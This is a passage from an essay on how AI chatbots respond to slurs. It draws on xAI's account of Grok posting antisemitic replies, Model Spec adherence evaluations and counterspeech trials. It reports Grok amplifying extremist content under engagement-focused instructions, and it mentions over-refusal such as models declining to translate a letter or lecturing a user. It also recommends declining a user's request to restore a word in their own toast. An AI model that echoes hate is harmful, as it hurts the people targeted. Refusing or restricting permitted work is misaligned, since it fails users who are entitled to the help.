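xAI deleted posts and apologised on 12 July. It said that a change to code separate from the underlying language model had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. It blamed three instructions in particular. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce views that users had already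 expressed in the thread. xAI removed the code.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it explains what triggered the posts better than why the model was capable of them. A bot told to match the tone of a thread full of antisemites will tend to sound antisemitic. But the three instructions don't mention Jews or Hitler, so the hostile content must have come from the thread, the model's training, or both. A model with more robust training might have followed the same instructions and been merely rude. xAI had also recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that line on the day of the posts, but the line wasn't among the three it blamed.

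OpenAI also lets users influence a model's tone, and a casual greeting can get a casual reply. The difference is that OpenAI ranks its rules on tone below its rule on hate, so a model that follows the Model Spec's ranking should not repeat a slur to match a user's tone.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. It gives several reasons why models fall short. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that had learned to refuse whenever it saw a slur would do well on requests for insults but fail the user with the old letter.

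Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

These figures provide little information about offensive messages, because Guo and Wolfe used fewer than three conversations per point on average and give no separate result for slurs or hate. They chose simple, everyday requests over attempts to trick the model, and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The grader was an OpenAI model, which might misinterpret a rule in the same way as the tested models. To reduce that risk, people checked the grading instructions and compared sample verdicts with human labels.

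*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. This kind of audit can't show which company's models behave better, because each company sets its own rules. A model can also obey a rule against preaching and still misread the intent of someone asking about a slur.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their developers' rules. Incident reports provide some of this evidence, but they mostly cover failures that somebody noticed. Grok's posts were public, and news outlets reported on them within hours. If a chatbot refuses to translate an old letter, or lectures a gay man about a word he uses for himself, usually only that user sees it.

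## Trials of ways to answer offensive remarks

Developers' rules don't make clear whether a model should object when a user asks for help with a formula and blames "the boche in accounts". Researchers have tested the effects of objecting to such remarks, mostly by replying to strangers on Twitter (now X) or challenging volunteers in laboratories. Neither setting is much like a private chat with a model, but the results give some idea of what a reply can achieve.

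### Replying to strangers

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether a stranger's rebuke would make white men use the n-word less. The 242 men in the experiment had all tweeted the word at another user and often used offensive language. Some received no reply. The others received a tweet from an account Munger controlled, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment. The account had either a white or a Black cartoon avatar and either a handful of followers or more than 500.

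Only rebukes from the white accounts with many followers had a significant effect. Men who received one used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group over the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. The difference was no longer detectable after two months. Among the 84 men whose profiles showed a real name or photograph, a rebuke from a Black account with few followers increased their use of the slur. This last result is especially uncertain because each group had only about 50 men before this split.

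A chatbot can't honestly copy the successful rebuke, which depended on the account seeming to belong to a white man with many followers. Munger also left out men who appeared to be using the slur with friends, so the results provide no evidence for correcting friendly uses. He never ran a parallel experiment on misogynist abuse because, for every slur he tried, including the b-word, too many people were using it as a term of endearment.

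In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues kept the sender constant and varied the message. They randomly assigned 1,350 people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets to receive no reply, an appeal to empathy, a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, or a picture of an animal with a joke telling them to stop tweeting. One appeal to empathy said that such language "really hurts" African Americans.

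People assigned to the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet than those in the control group. Over four weeks, they sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets. The warnings and jokes had no consistent effect. After a correction for testing several outcomes, even the result for deletion narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.053). The empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't change significantly, so some of them may simply have tweeted less about everything.

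*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up with 2,102 tweets. Some replies asked the sender to imagine being in the targeted group, some asked the sender to recall being attacked online, and some described a target's experience. Taken together, these perspective-based replies raised the deletion rate from 5.1% to 8.7%, about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The rate was 6.6% after replies that simply expressed disapproval, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Tweets that received perspective-based replies also got fewer likes, so the replies may have influenced other readers too.

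Few senders changed their minds in public. Of their 418 replies to the researchers' accounts, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostile message or attacked the account. Deleting a tweet doesn't necessarily mean the sender's mind has changed, since someone may do it just to end the embarrassment.

### Replies written by language models

A language model can tailor its reply to each post, which should help if people respond better to arguments about what they said. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hateful content. They compared standard messages written by people with tailored ones written by Llama 3, and appeals to empathy with warnings about consequences. The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

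| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The standard warning worked best, reducing hateful posts by about one per person compared with the control group. People who received the tailored appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their posts than people who received nothing. People made more hateful posts after the tailored warning than after the standard one.

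These results are weaker evidence of backfiring than the paper's title suggests. Of the researchers' 18 main comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The tailored messages also differed from the standard ones in both being written by a model and being adapted to the post. Bär and colleagues suggest recipients may have recognised and resented machine-written text, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of tailoring.

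Empathy worked better than warnings in the 2021 trial, but warnings worked better in 2024. Bär and colleagues think Twitter had become more hostile in the meantime, which would make appeals to empathy less persuasive. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume from these trials that either message will work everywhere.

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 replies written by GPT-4, many citing news articles, under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees, and measured how other readers reacted. For tweets that started a conversation and gained at least ten views, the number of new likes per view was 23% lower than in the control group. Among such tweets with at least 100 views, the drop was only 8% and not significant. There was no significant effect on tweets that were themselves replies.

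Newer models may write better replies. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Echoes of Norms*, 52 young people in China read hateful posts and then answers that GPT-5 had written for an openly labelled platform bot. They generally found the bot credible but its reasoning shallow. Answers that used facts and arguments tended to work better than emotional ones, especially in a friendly tone. Poor answers discouraged some readers from joining in and prompted others to write better ones themselves. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) also reports better results for tailored replies than the Twitter trial did. However, both studies measured readers' opinions of the replies, and a reply that impresses readers may not change the person who posted the insult.

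Replies that use no special technique may work just as well. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 conversations on German Twitter and finds that plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. The study was observational, so these replies may have been more common in conversations that were already calmer.

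### Confrontation in the laboratory

Laboratory studies are more encouraging. In 2006 Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark published three experiments in which someone challenged participants who had drawn stereotyped conclusions about Black people. The challenges, especially hostile ones, made participants angry with the challenger, but also made them feel bad about themselves. Afterwards they gave fewer stereotyped answers, whether the challenger was Black or white and whether the challenge was mild or harsh. In the third experiment they also reported less prejudiced attitudes.

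Most later studies have had similar results. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies. According to Simply Psychology's article of the same name, the benefit of confronting prejudice remained after a correction for journals' preference for positive results, and it was similar whether the challenge was direct or indirect, public or private. UCLA Anderson Review describes three studies in which white people who were challenged over a stereotype about one group then showed less bias against other groups too.

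Kroeper, in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, points out that the early experiments were limited to settings where most people disapproved of prejudice. Someone who feels guilty when confronted about a remark in a university laboratory may feel proud on a forum that rewards insults. That could explain why the laboratory results look better than those from Twitter in 2024.

People who challenge offensive remarks become less liked. Monteith argues that this doesn't reduce the benefit of the challenge, so anyone who wants to change behaviour should accept being liked less. The advice is harder to apply to a chatbot, since a user who dislikes its corrections can switch to one that never makes any.

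### The case for speaking up

There can be a reason to object even if the speaker won't change. The philosopher David Lewis noticed that whatever a speaker takes for granted tends to become accepted in the conversation unless someone objects. Rae Langton applies this to hostile speech in *Blocking as Counter-Speech* (2018). Someone who says "Even George could win" takes for granted that George is an unlikely winner. If the listener just says "Maybe", both of them will probably carry on as if that were settled. Asking "What do you mean, *even* George?" opens the assumption to question. Langton calls this blocking, and argues that it can make a hostile remark fail instead of merely contradicting it.

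The argument fits Schlenker's theory of slurs particularly well, because on that theory "boche" takes contempt for Germans for granted, and a model that answers "Which cell did the boche change?" has accepted that contempt. The argument fits less well if Stojnić and Lepore are right that the sound of the word causes the harm, since an objection comes after everyone has heard the word.

Silence also doesn't always mean agreement, since people may be shy, frightened or busy, and others usually know this. Wang and colleagues note that bystanders' silence can look like tolerance of hate, which is a good reason to speak up on a public forum. A private chat has no bystanders, and a model that fixes the formula without using the word has hardly endorsed it. The case for blocking is strongest when other people are reading or when the model's answer would have to build on the insult.

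Speaking up can also harm innocent people. Before posting anything, Podolak and colleagues had people check 1,282 replies that their system had drafted. The reviewers rejected 238 of them, nearly one in five, because the tweets being answered weren't hate speech. Without that check, the system would have publicly scolded people for harmless tweets, even though the researchers had tried to minimize false alarms when they built the detector.

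A reply can also spread the remark it criticises. Gennaro and colleagues chose not to send neutral replies as a comparison because they feared making hateful tweets more visible. To block a dogwhistle's hidden message, the model has to state it. This may make the phrase less effective with people who dislike the message, but it also teaches the code to people who might want to use it.

### Speakers who insist that a word is harmless

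Some speakers know that others object to a word but keep using it because they sincerely think the objection is wrong. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger imagines an elderly neighbour who recommends hiring Asian workers, praises their work ethic, and refers to them by old terms that many people consider slurs. When asked to stop, she replies that this is just what they're called and that she means nothing rude by it. Bolinger stipulates that she is sincere and feels no contempt.

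Bolinger thinks it is surprisingly hard to defend the obvious answer, that the neighbour doesn't know what the words mean. Defending it requires deciding whose usage fixes a word's meaning. If each speaker's own usage does, nobody can ever be wrong about a slur. If the word's history does, "queer" should still be a slur. If the community's usage does, the neighbour can reply that everyone she talks to uses the words as she does. She also belongs to several overlapping communities, and there may be no fact about which of them sets the meaning of her words.

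Bolinger's better answer relies on how other people will understand her. For example, Gus, a botanist, knows that peanuts aren't technically nuts. He brings peanut brownies to his daughter's nursery and announces that they contain no nuts. This is true by botanists' standards, but a child with an allergy could die. Gus has a strong reason to speak differently there, and he can do so without admitting that he was wrong about botany.

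In the same way, the neighbour's sincerity is evidence about her feelings, but it doesn't change what listeners can be expected to hear. Bolinger adds that the wishes of the group's members carry special weight. An outsider who keeps using a name they have rejected disrespects those wishes, whatever the outsider thinks of the word.

For Bolinger, a listener's offense isn't enough to rule out a word. The speaker must also be able to reasonably expect people to hear it as derogatory, so one person's outrage at "refrigerator" wouldn't count. Some cases remain unclear, because a word can be an insult in one circle and ordinary in another. A speaker who keeps using a word after someone objects is sometimes right that it isn't a slur where they live. A model should therefore be open to evidence that local usage differs, but "I don't mean anything by it" isn't such evidence.

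### Five possible replies

The table lists the closest evidence for five ways of handling a word that is or may be offensive. None of the trials tested a chatbot answering its own user.

| Reply | Closest evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the word | On Twitter, appeals to empathy led to more deletions than silence in two trials and fewer in one | Seeming to accept the insult |
| Reword without comment | None in these trials | The user doesn't notice, or changes it back |
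| Ask what the user means | Challenging questions made some of Wang and colleagues' readers think and others resist | Sounding like an accusation |
| Explain the word's effect | Hangartner and colleagues' appeals to empathy helped a little; Bär and colleagues' didn't | Teaching someone a code |
| Decline | None in these trials | Failing an honest user |

The evidence only slightly favours explaining the effect of a remark over accusing the speaker. Most laboratory challenges worked even when they were hostile, so accusations don't always backfire. The better reason for a model to leave the speaker's motives out of its answer is that it doesn't know them.

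### Four exchanges

Suppose a user is writing a toast for a French cousin who is marrying a German. The draft includes a joke that nobody expected a boche to win over Grandmother, and the user says the word comes from charming old family letters. A good reply would supply the improved toast and add, "I've changed 'boche' to 'German', because it was a wartime insult and some guests may hear it that way." If the model ignored the word, the user might learn what it means only after offending the bride's parents. If it changed the word silently, the user might put it back for period flavour. The model doesn't need to ask about intent, because the user has already said where the word came from, and refusing to help would punish an honest mistake. This choice rests mainly on judgement, with some support from Bolinger's observation that many people who use such terms unknowingly are embarrassed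 when corrected and try to avoid them afterwards.

In the second exchange, a gay man asks for a funnier last line for a birthday card to an old friend, who is also gay. The card calls the friend the f-word, which the two have called each other for twenty years. The model should write the line and leave the slur in the card. Its developer's rules may stop it from typing the slur, but it can work on the rest of the card without suggesting that the user was wrong to write it. He could be lying about being gay, but the friend receiving the card knows whether he is, so believing him risks little. The model should be more careful if he wants to post the joke under a stranger's photograph.

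Munger's abandoned experiment supports part of this choice, because it shows how often people use slurs affectionately and how hard it is for an outsider to tell when they do. Insiders would probably not welcome a lecture, but none of these trials measured how they feel when a machine corrects them.

The third user runs a baseball fan page and wants a wittier version of this caption for a photograph of a Black player: "Our new shortstop is a real Monday." The caption could be a joke about a slow start to the season, but "Monday" is also sometimes a coded racial slur. eCampusOntario's *Language, Power, and Privilege* reports that a police officer lost his job in 2012 partly for calling a baseball player one. The model could write a caption about slow starts and explain, "I've avoided 'Monday' because some people use it as a racial slur, and readers may take it that way here."

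That reply is useful to an innocent user and gives a hostile one nothing to argue with, because it makes no claim about what the user meant. Asking "Did you mean that as a slur?" would be worse, since both users would say no. The reply reveals the code, but this one is already public, and the user needs to know it to understand the problem. The model would have more reason to leave out an obscure code on a public forum, where thousands of people might learn it from the reply. If the user had only written "I hate Mondays" under a picture of a coffee cup, the chance of a coded meaning would be far too low to justify saying anything. The threshold for saying something is also a matter of judgement, because it depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake.

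The last exchange returns to the wedding toast. The user answers, "I know some people don't like it, but that's just what our family calls them. Put it back." On Bolinger's account of word choice, the word is now stronger evidence about the user's attitude, because ignorance can no longer explain it. It still doesn't prove contempt, as the neighbour's case shows. The model can accept that the user means no harm and point out that the German guests don't share the family's habit. It should then decline to put the word back but still finish the toast. This is a small inconvenience, since the user can easily type one word. If the user explains that the bride calls herself a boche and suggested the joke, the model should reconsider, because that affects how people will hear it.

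When a user keeps mentioning "the boche in accounts" while asking for help with formulas, the model can explain the word once, then write "your colleague" and get on with the formula. Repeating the explanation every time might discourage the habit or just annoy the user. The trials tested only single replies, so they can't show which, and Hangartner and colleagues list repeated replies as a subject for future research. If the user instead asks for a list of insults for Germans in the office, the model should decline, even if the user says it's a joke.
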